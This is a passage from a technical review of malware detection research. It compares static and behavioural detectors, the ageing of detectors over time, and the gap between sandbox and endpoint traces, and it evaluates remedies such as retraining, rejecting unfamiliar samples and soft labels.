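| April 2020 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| July 2020 | 23.2 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| August 2020 | 9.2 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| September 2020 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 27.0 | 3.4 | 16.8 |

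The rules missed less malware from new families in 11 of the 12 months. The gap was largest in the first four months, when new families made up less than 4% of the malware. In November 2019 there were fewer than 90 samples from new families in total, so the figures for single months are rough.

New families explain little of the static model's late drop in detection. With each group weighted by its share of the malware, the static model missed 17.1% in September 2020 and the rules missed 5.4%, a gap of 11.6 points. About 10 of those points come from families that were in the training data. Those families had evidently changed in ways that affected their files more than their recorded behaviour. This supports the idea that behaviour changes more slowly than code, but for a different reason than new families reusing old techniques.

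Some of the new families may also be old ones under another name. The team's main example is a sample of Fynloski, a family that first appears in the data in January 2020. The static model scored it only 0.36, while several rules matched it, including one derived from a family labelled DarkKomet. Fynloski is Microsoft's name for DarkComet, a remote-control tool that other companies call DarkKomet. The rules therefore detected a known program that the static model had missed, which is useful but is not evidence about a new family.

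The table may describe the rules alone, although the team labels it as the version with Gemini's second opinion. The miss rate averages 5.8% over the twelve months, which fits the 94.2% recall of the rules alone better than the 93.6% reported with Gemini. The paper also mentions a more noticeable loss of recall in the last few months when Gemini decides the doubtful cases, and the table contains no such loss. If the table describes the rules alone, the full method aged somewhat more than these figures suggest.

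### A weaker static model than the original

Yang and colleagues ran almost the same static test when they released the dataset. Their model also used decision trees trained on the first month, with the threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate. In September 2020 it missed 5.8% of malware from known families, compared with 15.3% for Trident's static model. Across all malware that month, it missed 7.2%, only about two percentage points more than the rules did.

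The difference may come from the training data. The first month of the full dataset contains about 17,600 benign programs (calculated by subtraction), but the Trident team had sandbox reports for only 7,006 of them. Having fewer benign programs also makes the threshold less reliable. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on the programs available for setting it allows at most four false alarms, so one or two unusual files could move the threshold enough to change how much malware the model caught.

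The two tests don't cover the same programs, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Restricting both methods to programs with reports compared them fairly on equal data. But static features are available for every file, and a developer who wanted the best static model would have used every file. The rules' advantage over that model might be much smaller than in the published comparison.

The timing of the fall is also odd for gradual ageing. Yang and colleagues tested four older static models on the same months. The one trained on the EMBER dataset, with files from 2017 and 2018, had its highest F1 in June 2020 (97.8%) and its lowest in September (92.1%). Models of different ages all did badly in August and September, so those months probably contained unusual malware. A new packer could produce this pattern, but neither study tested for one.

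A change in the types of malware could have a similar effect. In Dambra and colleagues' experiments, the static detector caught 97% of spyware and the dynamic one 83%. For file-infecting viruses, the figures were 89% and 94%. A month with more viruses and less spyware would therefore favour the dynamic detector even if neither had aged. Dambra and colleagues didn't split their data by date, because they had only 100 samples per family, so their results can't be used to measure ageing.

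### Ordinary classifiers on the same reports

If behaviour went out of date slowly, the performance of any good classifier trained on the reports should have stayed steady over time. *Trident* trained three classifiers for comparison. One is Neurlux, the neural network that Kaya and colleagues adapted for their endpoint study. The other two are bag-of-strings models, which hash the entries of each report into 4,096 positions, much as MalDy does. One uses logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each position, and the other uses boosted decision trees.

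| Detector | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurlux | 92.5 | 95.7 | 0.97 |
| Bag of strings, decision trees | 91.3 | 94.5 | 2.51 |
| Bag of strings, logistic regression | 89.0 | 92.8 | 3.19 |

Neurlux did slightly better than the rules for the first six months and worse than them for the last six. All three classifiers got worse over the year, while the rules held steady on the same reports. The reports evidently contained enough information to recognise the later malware, but these classifiers had learned to rely on details that stopped being useful.

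The team suggests that Gemini avoids such details because of its background knowledge. For example, it can identify Spotify as a music service, so it wouldn't treat the name as a sign of malware, as a classifier trained on one sandbox could. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge, because the rules also went through a strict check against benign programs and Gemini reviewed doubtful cases a second time during the test. Without this second review, the rules produced more false alarms than Neurlux.

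### What Gemini may have known in advance

Gemini's training data runs to January 2025, more than four years after the last program in the test, so it may have included BODMAS itself or reports about the same malware. The *Trident* team therefore repeated part of the experiment on nearly 4,900 malicious programs first seen in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same cutoff date, wrote rules from 4,307 of them. The rules caught 93.9% of the other 589, close to the 94.2% in the original test.

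This is good evidence that Gemini can write effective rules without having memorised the samples. We can learn little about ageing from it, because the training and test programs came from the same period. The team had no new benign files, so they checked the 2026 rules against the old benign programs and could not measure false alarms on new software. A rule might pass that check even if it matches a component that became common in harmless software after 2020.

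The new samples also don't rule out that Gemini benefited from descriptions of attacks published between 2020 and 2024, which it could draw on when it wrote rules for malware from 2019. Those descriptions didn't exist in September 2019, and the static model and Neurlux didn't have them. Removing this advantage would require writing rules from older samples and testing them on malware that appeared after Gemini's cutoff.

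The team didn't test Trident on endpoints either. Every verdict requires a sandbox report, which can take five minutes or more to produce, so the current system is too slow to check a program that a user has just opened. The rules could run on endpoint traces if these recorded the same fields, but it is unknown whether the rules would avoid the losses that Kaya and colleagues measured.

### Twelve years of Android apps

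The evidence from Android covers a much longer period. In work by a team that overlaps with LAMDA's, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, again without 2015. They described each app in three ways:

- static features, such as permissions and web addresses
- dynamic features taken from VirusTotal's sandbox reports
- features of the call graph (which functions call which)

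They kept only apps for which they had all three, so every comparison uses the same apps.

The models were trained on apps from 2013 and never updated. The table shows LightGBM's AUC in percent, so random guessing would score 50.

| Test apps | Static F1 | Dynamic F1 | Static AUC | Dynamic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 98.4 | 94.0 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 34.7 | 82.3 | 74.5 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 25.3 | 84.0 | 65.1 |

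The dynamic model started and ended lower than the static one, but the F1 scores don't clearly show that dynamic features aged faster. The dynamic F1 fell by about 60 points and the static F1 by 56, while the averages for 2018 to 2025 have standard deviations of more than 20 points. In the other five types of model that Kamol and colleagues tested, the static F1 fell by more points than the dynamic F1.

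For all six types of model, AUC fell by 13 to 17 points with static features and by 28 to 33 points with dynamic ones. AUC deserves more weight than F1 here because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of malware, which fell from 37,061 of about 114,000 apps in 2014 to 760 of about 55,600 in 2024.

For example, a detector that always caught 90% of malware and flagged 5% of benign apps would have an F1 of about 90% with the 2014 numbers but only about 33% with the 2024 numbers. The shortage of malware affects static and dynamic features alike, and it could explain much of the apparent collapse in the later years.

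### Changes in benign apps

Kamol and colleagues also measured how much the features themselves had changed since 2013. They used the Jeffreys divergence, which compares how often each value of a feature occurs in two years:

divergence = (*p*₁ − *q*₁) × log(*p*₁ / *q*₁) + (*p*₂ − *q*₂) × log(*p*₂ / *q*₂) + …

Here *p* is the share of apps with a given value in 2013 and *q* is the share in a later year. If 10% of apps had a certain permission in 2013 and 30% have it later, the divergence is 0.27, of which 0.22 comes from apps with the permission and 0.05 from apps without it. If the shares were the same in both years, the divergence would be zero. The team averaged the divergence over all features.

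Benign apps changed more than malware on this measure. The call graphs of benign apps changed most, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. The static and dynamic features of malware stayed fairly close to those of 2013, which seems hard to reconcile with the models' poor results. The average may be misleading, because a model may depend on only a few of the 17,483 dynamic features.

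Benign apps can also change a lot without causing many errors, since they can gain many new features and still not resemble malware. Chow and colleagues found that new benign apps contributed little to the decay of their detector, and the old models in LAMDA raised fewer false alarms over time.

Kamol and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the three descriptions to see whether they led to the same verdicts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 in 2014 and had fallen below zero by 2024. In 2024 and 2025, the dynamic model disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps, more often than either of the others did.

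More than 98% of the apps in those two years are benign, so most of these disagreements concern harmless apps. The dynamic model may have wrongly flagged them, or it may have passed apps that the other two wrongly flagged. Either way, it wasn't a stable backup for the other two. When the team withheld the dynamic features from a model trained on all three descriptions, the model's F1 improved slightly in several years. When they withheld the static features, its F1 fell sharply in nearly every year.

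Some results are more favourable to behaviour. Adding dynamic features to static ones raised a support vector machine's F1 score on the 2018 to 2025 apps from 33.3 to 41.6. The static features of the root, mecor and fusob families changed a great deal, while the dynamic features of some families changed less. Behaviour can therefore go out of date more slowly than code in some families, even if it doesn't on average.

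### Permissions and system calls

Static features also did better in an older Android comparison. In Sabbah and colleagues' random-split test on KronoDroid's phone data, a random forest was 4 percentage points more accurate with static features than with system calls. When they trained on apps from 2008 to 2014 and tested on later ones, the gap grew to 19 points, with an accuracy of 0.95 for static features and 0.76 for system calls.

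System calls vary more between devices than events such as created files and sent messages do, so the result is only weak evidence of how quickly a list of such events would go out of date.

Behaviour was more helpful for family attribution. Models trained on malware from 2008 to 2012 had an accuracy of 0.37 on later samples with static features alone and 0.47 with static features and system calls. Both figures are low, but the system calls evidently contained information that remained useful after the code had changed.

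Sabbah and colleagues also tried two language models, giving them 30 labelled examples before each question, but drift still affected both. However, the team had first compressed each app's features into 30 unnamed numbers, so the models couldn't use any knowledge of what a permission or system call means. In most of the experiments, each test also used only ten apps per year. These findings therefore don't contradict the Trident result, in which Gemini read the original reports.

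### Why the Windows and Android results differ

The two 2026 studies overlap less than they seem to, because Trident's test lasted only one year, which corresponds to the first row of the McNdroid results. At that point the Android models still worked well with both kinds of features. Their severe losses came later, and nobody has tested Trident's rules for that long.

Kan and colleagues found less drift on Windows than on Android. Changes to Android's rules for apps can end a behaviour altogether. Sabbah and colleagues give the example of Android 9, which restricted access to call logs. Malware that depended on this access would have had to change its behaviour as well as its code.

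Another difference is what the dynamic features describe. In McNdroid, strings, file paths and internet domains influenced the 2014 dynamic model most, with about 70% of the measured importance between them. These are mostly names, and attackers can replace a domain or a file name as easily as they can repack a program, while the program still contacts a server in the same way. A model that relies on names can therefore go out of date quickly even if malware keeps doing the same things.

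Changes in the sandboxes may have made the Android results worse. VirusTotal has added sandboxes over the years, so reports on apps from 2013 and 2025 may come from different systems. In Kamol and colleagues' analysis, permissions had 3.3% of the dynamic model's measured importance in 2014 and exactly zero in both later periods. This could happen if later reports no longer recorded permissions, although the measurement can't confirm it. Trident's reports also come from several sandboxes, but its programs span a much shorter period.

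Using a language model may matter more than any of these differences. Trident compared a classifier trained on static features with a language model's rules on behaviour, so both the method and the data differed. Neurlux and the bag-of-strings models are trained classifiers that use behaviour. For a language model applied to code, Sabbah and colleagues cite LAMD, an Android detector. LAMD's F1 stayed around 0.9 on three successively later sets of apps, while Drebin's fell from 0.81 to 0.62.

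| | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Static features | Got worse (Trident's static model, Drebin) | Steady (LAMD) |
| Behaviour | Got worse (Neurlux, bag of strings) | Steady (Trident's rules) |

In these tests, whether a detector used a language model predicts whether it held up, but its type of features doesn't. The comparison is limited because Trident and LAMD worked on different platforms with different data, and a language model may know about malware that appeared after the training samples. It still gives reason to doubt that behaviour alone made Trident's rules last.

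### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would build all four combinations in the table from the same programs. The language model's training would have to end before the test period begins, and each month of the test would need new benign software as well as new malware. Two or three years would be enough to distinguish ageing from a couple of bad months.

The sandbox would also have to stay the same. The team could run each program on one fixed system within days of its appearance, while the servers it relies on still work. A second run on an up-to-date system would show how much changing the sandbox affects the results. Endpoint traces for some of the programs would show whether rules that keep working in a sandbox also work on users' computers.

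If both behavioural detectors stayed accurate longer than both static ones, the use of behaviour would explain the difference. If the two detectors that use a language model stayed accurate longest, the model's background knowledge would be the better explanation. A simpler first test is already possible, because the Trident team has rules written from 2026 malware. Researchers could run these rules unchanged on malicious and benign programs from 2027, alongside a static model trained on the same 2026 samples.

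## Which cause accounts for most of the loss, and what the remedies show

When a sandbox-trained detector moves to real computers (endpoints), the change of environment probably causes more of the performance loss than the harder mix of malware does. Kaya and colleagues' detector lost 76.5 percentage points, 30 of them because of the mix of malware families. Most of the rest seems to come from differences between sandbox and endpoint traces. For a detector trained on endpoints, harder malware is the larger cause.

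Kaya and colleagues could not measure how much drift adds to the loss, because their data covers only a few months. Other teams found that retraining with recent labels restored much of the accuracy lost to drift. Remedies for the difference between sandboxes and endpoints have achieved less. The best combination of remedies that Kaya and colleagues tried on sandbox-trained models raised detection on endpoints from about 17% to 22%.

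### Dividing up the loss

The table lists four results for MalDy-style models, in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HABO | HABO, original family mix | 93.2 | 99.0 |
| HABO | HABO, endpoint family mix | 63.2 | 94.2 |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5 | 87.5 |
| HABO | Endpoints | 16.7 | 78.4 |

Only the 30-point loss attributed to the samples comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same models classified two selections of malware from the same sandbox. Subtracting each of the other detection rates from the one above it would assign 14 points to the variety of endpoints and 33 to training in a sandbox, but those comparisons were not controlled.

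The 63.2% and 49.5% results differ in both training data and test data. The HABO models were trained on 46,400 malicious programs and the endpoint models on about 500. Kaya and colleagues matched the malware families in the tests but not the benign software, so the HABO test has almost none of the Windows Defender updates that make false alarms more likely on endpoints.

The 49.5% and 16.7% results come from the same test, but the training sets differ in both malware and kind of trace. The 33-point gap therefore combines the effects of training in the wrong environment and on the wrong malware. A larger endpoint training set would probably raise the 49.5% and widen the gap.

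A simpler comparison leaves out the endpoint-trained models. With the families in the same proportions, the HABO models' detection rate falls from 63.2% in the sandbox to 16.7% on endpoints, a loss of 46.5 points. The environment probably causes most of this loss, but some comes from harder benign programs and harder samples within each family.

Each cause's share of the loss also depends on the order of the steps. The detection rate on endpoints, 16.7%, is about 26% of the 63.2% rate in the sandbox. If moving to endpoints cut detection to that fraction for any malware, making that move first would lower the rate from 93.2% to 24.6%, a loss of almost 69 points, and the change of families would then lower it by only 8 more. Nobody has measured the steps in that order, because a vendor's earlier checks stop most of the common malware before the behavioural detector can record it.

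The drop in AUC also suggests that the environment is the main cause, because the family mix accounts for less than a quarter of it (4.8 of 20.6 points).

Kaya and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the distribution of malware, which seems to contradict this. But they measure the loss as the 44-point drop from the sandbox score to the 49.5% that endpoint-trained models reach, and the family mix accounts for 30 of those points. A company that already collects endpoint traces therefore has most to gain from handling hard samples better, while the environment is the bigger problem for a team with only sandbox traces.

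To separate the causes properly, a team would have to run the endpoint programs in a sandbox within days of their appearance. Both tests would then contain the same programs and differ only in the environment.

### Drift in a few months of data

Kaya and colleagues consider the six months covered by their endpoint data too short for malware to change significantly. Their sandbox results support this view. The HABO models still caught 95% of the malware in HABO's traces that was newer than their training data, so any drift in those months can have lowered the detection rate on those traces by at most five percentage points.

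A vendor that kept the same detector for several years would probably also lose accuracy to drift. The 76.5 points don't measure that further loss, so the best evidence on drift comes from retraining experiments.

### Retraining with new labels

If a detector fails because its training data is old, recent labels should help even if nothing else changes. *Trident* tested this on Windows programs from the BODMAS dataset. Each month, it retrained its static model with correct labels for a random 1% of the previous month's programs, an average of about 66 programs a month.

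Average recall over the year rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and the false-positive rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%. A few dozen labels a month were therefore enough to catch about a third of the malware that the fixed model missed. BODMAS had already found that labeling randomly chosen programs worked about as well as using more complex methods to choose them.

This is good evidence that outdated training data caused much of the static model's decline. It doesn't show whether retraining would help a behavioural detector as much, because the team didn't retrain Neurlux or the bag-of-strings models, which also got worse during the year.

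Kamol and colleagues tested retraining on both kinds of feature with McNdroid, their collection of Android apps. They used a monthly active learning method from a 2023 study by Yizheng Chen, Ding and Wagner. Each month, software selects the apps that seem most useful to label, an analyst labels them, and the model trains on them. The table shows F1 scores for different numbers of labels.

| Labels per month | Static, 2016–2017 | Static, 2018–2025 | Dynamic, 2016–2017 | Dynamic, 2018–2025 |
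|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.5 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 34.2 |
| 100 | 82.6 | 67.2 | 62.0 | 39.3 |
| 200 | 86.2 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 45.3 |
| 400 | 87.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 46.1 |

Without retraining, LightGBM scored 35.7 with static features and 25.3 with dynamic ones on the apps from 2018 to 2025. Fresh labels therefore recovered a lot of the lost performance, especially with static features. But doubling the labels from 200 to 400 a month added less than one point in that period, so more labels alone are unlikely to close the gap.

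The low dynamic scores are partly due to the active-learning model, which evidently works poorly with dynamic features even before much time has passed. On apps from 2014, it reached 73.9 with dynamic features and 400 labels a month, while LightGBM reached 85.2 without any new labels.

In another experiment, which gives a better idea of what full retraining can achieve, the same team trained models from scratch on all the labelled apps in the training data up to 2025. The average F1 was 91.4 with static features and 75.6 with dynamic ones. The 16-point gap more likely comes from incomplete reports. Outdated training data can't explain it, because both models had labels from every year. Kamol and colleagues suggest that sparse and variable sandbox reports also explain why dynamic features were worse at separating malware families.

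Recent data was also a poor replacement for old data. When the team updated a static model year by year without keeping earlier apps, its average F1 fell from 72.7 after the 2023 update to 31.8 after the 2025 update. The data from the last two years contains little malware to learn from. When the team mixed in stored examples from earlier years, the final score was 74.6.

### Choosing which samples to label

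An analyst can label only a small share of new programs, so several tools try to pick out the ones that differ from the training data. Kamol and colleagues tested one called CADE. As Yang, Lie and Papernot explain in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, CADE trains a neural network to place samples of the same class close together and samples of different classes far apart. It then measures how far a new sample is from the centre of each class, and marks the sample as drifting if even the nearest centre is far away.

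With 400 labels a month, CADE scored 20.6 with static features and 14.4 with dynamic ones on the apps from 2018 to 2025. Both scores are lower than LightGBM's without retraining. Although the classifiers differ, the comparison shows that adding labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. Benign apps changed more than malware in this collection, so CADE may have selected many unusual but harmless apps that the model already classified correctly.

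Drift detection can also be used to decide when to retrain. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, using the five largest malware families in KronoDroid's phone data. They sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50 samples. Their classifiers had to distinguish each successive batch from a fixed set of samples from another family.

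Their drift detector draws a boundary around most of the samples in one batch, without using labels, and applies the same boundary to the next batch. It then compares the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it in the two batches. For example, if 5 of 50 samples fall outside in the first batch, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of 50 fall outside in the next, the ratio is 15/35, or 0.43. With a drift threshold of 0.2, the change of 0.32 triggers retraining.

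The table shows the results for a small neural network.

| When the model retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| After every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
| When the boundary test found drift | 94.9% | about 65% |
| When a clustering test found drift | 94.8% | about 58% |

The clustering test comes from *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, the earlier KronoDroid study that retrained only after a noticeable change. Both tests avoided more than half of the retraining and lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

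The benefit of retraining is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Berruz Chungata and colleagues had too few samples for a separate validation set, so they tuned each model on the same samples they used to score it. A model retrained on every batch was therefore tuned for every test, rather than only for the first one like the model that was never retrained.

The test also included no benign apps, so it could not measure false alarms. The classifiers used static and dynamic features together, so the results can't show how quickly the dynamic features alone go out of date. Retraining still needs labels, although the drift test does not.

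### Withholding a verdict

A detector can also leave unfamiliar programs unclassified and pass them to an analyst. Transcend (2017) and its faster successor Transcendent (2022) do this by comparing a new program with the training examples of each class.

Suppose the classifier labels invoice.exe as malware. Transcend measures how different the program is from the malware in the training data. It then calculates a p-value, which is the share of malicious training programs that are at least as different from the rest of their class. If 4 of 100 malicious programs are at least as different, the p-value for malware is 0.04.

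Transcend calculates a p-value for the benign class in the same way and derives two measures:

- Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class.
- Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

If the benign p-value is 0.01, invoice.exe has a credibility of 0.04 and a confidence of 0.99. It resembles malware more than benign software but isn't typical of either, so the low credibility is a reason to withhold the verdict. A program with p-values of 0.60 for malware and 0.55 for benign software has high credibility but a confidence of only 0.45, because it resembles both classes.

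Kaya and colleagues used a different drift detector, ReAct, which works with any neural network. It limits unusually strong signals near the end of the network so that the network's scores better reflect how unfamiliar an input is. They adjusted ReAct to reject a chosen share of traces from HABO, the sandbox that supplied the training data, then applied it to traces from the other two sources.

| Test traces | HABO traces rejected | Malware rejected | Benign rejected | TPR on accepted traces |
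|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal sandbox | 5% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 79.2% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | 15% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Endpoints | 5% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| Endpoints | 15% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 25.6% |

The 25.6% in the last row is the share of malware caught among the traces that ReAct accepted. Those traces included only 32.3% of the endpoint malware, so the detector caught about 8% of all the malware without help, compared with 16.7% when it classified everything.

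Analysts would have to find the rest. Based on the numbers in the endpoint test, they would receive about 270 malicious and 3,760 benign programs, nearly half of the test set. Rejection does little to narrow their search, because about 7% of these programs would be malicious, compared with 5% of the full test set.

ReAct rejected many benign traces as well as malware, which supports the environment explanation, because a different sandbox can make harmless programs look unfamiliar and new types of malware can't. It rejected many benign traces even from VirusTotal's sandbox, whose programs came from the same kinds of public collection as HABO's. In earlier research on concept drift, detectors mainly rejected malware, because benign software had changed less.

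### Training on pairs of traces

Simply combining training reports from two sandboxes, which might have led the model to learn patterns more general than the details of one sandbox, hardly helped. It raised endpoint detection to 17.5% at most. Kaya and colleagues therefore tried invariant learning, which trains a model to treat two traces of the same program alike.

They used about 15,000 programs that had traces from both HABO and VirusTotal's sandbox. Part of the model, the encoder, turns each trace into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training normally minimises a classification loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the correct labels. The team added a term for the similarity of the paired embeddings:

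*L*(pairs) = −(1 / |*D*|) × Σ cos( enc(*x*), enc(*x*′) )

*L*(total) = *L*(classification) + *α* × *L*(pairs)

Here *D* is the set of pairs, and *x* and *x*′ are two traces of the same program. The cosine is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because of the minus sign, greater similarity lowers the loss. If the embeddings of the two invoice.exe traces have a cosine of 0.9, the pair adds −0.9 to the sum, compared with −0.2 for a cosine of 0.2.

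The setting *α* controls how much this similarity counts. If *α* is too high, the encoder can satisfy the added term by giving every program almost the same embedding, and the classifier would then be unable to tell programs apart.

The team started from a model they had already trained on a more realistic mix of families, which had a 20.0% detection rate on endpoints. The detection rates with the added term were as follows.

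| *α* | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint TPR | 20.0% | 19.1% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 20.6% |

The largest gain, 1.6 points, amounts to about six of the 400 malicious test programs. It also comes from the best of four settings compared on the test data, so chance could account for much of it.

The method changed what the model learned. A simple classifier could tell from an embedding which sandbox a trace came from in 94% of cases before the term was added, but in only 74% afterwards. Yet endpoint detection hardly improved, probably because the two sandboxes differ from real computers in many of the same ways. For example, neither has an ordinary user, so comparing them can't teach a model to ignore that absence.

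On the team's public leaderboard, the model that scored 21.6% on endpoints caught 69.0% of the malware in HABO's traces, compared with 93.2% for the original model. A developer who had only HABO's traces for testing would therefore have rejected the better endpoint detector.

### Adding endpoint traces

Adding traces from more real computers helped much more. When Kaya and colleagues trained on one endpoint trace per program, the detection rate on endpoints was 43.0%. It rose to 44.8% with two traces per program and 49.5% with four, but going from four to 16 added only 0.4 points. The programs stayed the same, so the gain came from recording each one more times, usually on different computers.

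This is direct evidence that variation between computers affects detection. It also shows why a large sandbox collection is a poor substitute. About 500 malicious programs from endpoints produced a much better endpoint detector than 46,400 from HABO, although part of that advantage came from training on the right kinds of malware.

A team with only a few endpoint traces can still use sandbox data. Kaya and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on HABO by continuing its training on endpoint traces. In one version they adjusted only the final layer, which turns the embedding into a score, and in another they adjusted the whole network.

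With less than 30% of the endpoint data, or roughly 150 malicious programs, adjusting only the final layer worked best, with detection rates three to five points higher than the alternatives. The encoder had evidently learned some features from sandbox data that were also useful on endpoints. With more data, training a new model on endpoint traces alone worked better, and adjusting the whole network was usually worst.

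### Correcting labels and family weights

Two other remedies address the choice of samples. Soft labels are meant to reduce the harm from borderline samples. Under the usual rule, a program with five antivirus detections counts as entirely benign and one with six as entirely malicious. A soft label instead rises gradually with the number of detections:

*y* = min( (*d* / *β*)^*θ*, 1 )

Here *d* is the number of engines that flag the program. Kaya and colleagues set *β* to 20 and *θ* to 0.75 without careful tuning. A program with six detections then gets a label of (6/20)^0.75, or 0.41, and one with ten gets 0.59. Any program with 20 or more gets 1. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly toward a high score for a Roblox program that six engines flagged by mistake.

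Soft labels raised the MalDy-style model's endpoint rate from 49.5% to 50.6% and the Neurlux-style model's from 43.5% to 49.2%. The Neurlux-style model probably gained more because its network is more complex and can more easily memorise wrong labels. These gains suggest that labelling errors contribute to the models' poor performance on endpoint samples.

Kaya and colleagues nevertheless think label errors have minimal effect overall, because old and new labels agreed for 97% of the endpoint training programs. This may be too optimistic, since the other 3% of about 17,000 programs would be around 500, which is about the number of malicious programs in the training set.

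The team changed how often each malware family appeared in the training data for sandbox-trained models. They first gave every family equal weight, so that Virut would no longer dominate. This lowered the MalDy-style model's endpoint rate from 16.7% to 15.9% and the Neurlux-style model's from 10.2% to 8.6%. The data had more than 600 families, and equal weighting gave those with only a few samples or doubtful names as much influence as Emotet.

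They then copied the family mix of the endpoint training data, which raised the rates to 20.0% and 11.4%. The right mix helps, but a gain of 3.3 points is only a tenth of the difference between the HABO-trained and endpoint-trained MalDy-style models, so most of that difference must have another cause. Some of it could still come from the samples, because reweighting can't add families that the sandbox collection lacks or make an ordinary Emotet sample resemble one that passed a vendor's static checks.

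### Costs and gains

The table compares the main remedies. The results use different measures and datasets, so the sizes of the gains are comparable only among the rows that report TPR at 1% FPR on endpoints.

| Remedy | Main cost | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, Windows static model | Labels for 1% of programs | Recall 93.6% → 95.8% | Drift |
| Active learning, Android static features, 2018–2025 | 400 labels a month | F1 35.7 → 70.5 (different models) | Drift |
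| Active learning, Android dynamic features, 2018–2025 | 400 labels a month | F1 25.3 → 46.1 (different models) | Drift, in part |
| Drift-triggered retraining, Android families | Labels for each retraining | Accuracy 82.5% → 94.9% | Drift |
| Withholding verdicts | Analysts check nearly half of the programs | TPR 16.7% → 25.6%, accepted traces only | Environment |
| Adding a second sandbox | More sandbox reports | TPR 17.3% → 17.5% | Neither clearly |
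| Paired sandbox traces | Every paired program run twice | TPR 20.0% → 21.6% | Environment, weakly |
| Four endpoint traces per program instead of one | Monitoring more computers | TPR 43.0% → 49.5% | Environment |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | A small set of endpoint traces | TPR 3 to 5 points above training from scratch | Environment or samples |
| Soft labels | Antivirus vote counts | TPR 49.5% → 50.6% | Samples |
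| Equal family weights | Family labels | TPR 16.7% → 15.9% | None |
| Endpoint family mix | Knowledge of families on endpoints | TPR 16.7% → 20.0% | Samples |
| Training on endpoints instead of HABO | Large-scale monitoring of users' computers | TPR 16.7% → 49.5% | Environment and samples |

Soft labels and family weights are easy enough to add that they are worth trying even for a small gain. The large improvement requires endpoint traces, which few teams outside antivirus companies can collect. For teams without them, Kaya and colleagues recommend choosing the model that scores best on a sandbox that did not supply the training data. This raised the endpoint rate of the HABO-trained model from 11.2% to 13.9%.

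The 2026 studies of retraining and of Trident's rules all concern changes over time, and none tested its remedy on endpoint traces. The public leaderboard lets other teams test remedies on these traces without access to users' data. It lists six models, all submitted by Kaya and colleagues on 5 March 2025. The best, trained on endpoint traces with soft labels and invariant learning, caught 51.8% of the malware.
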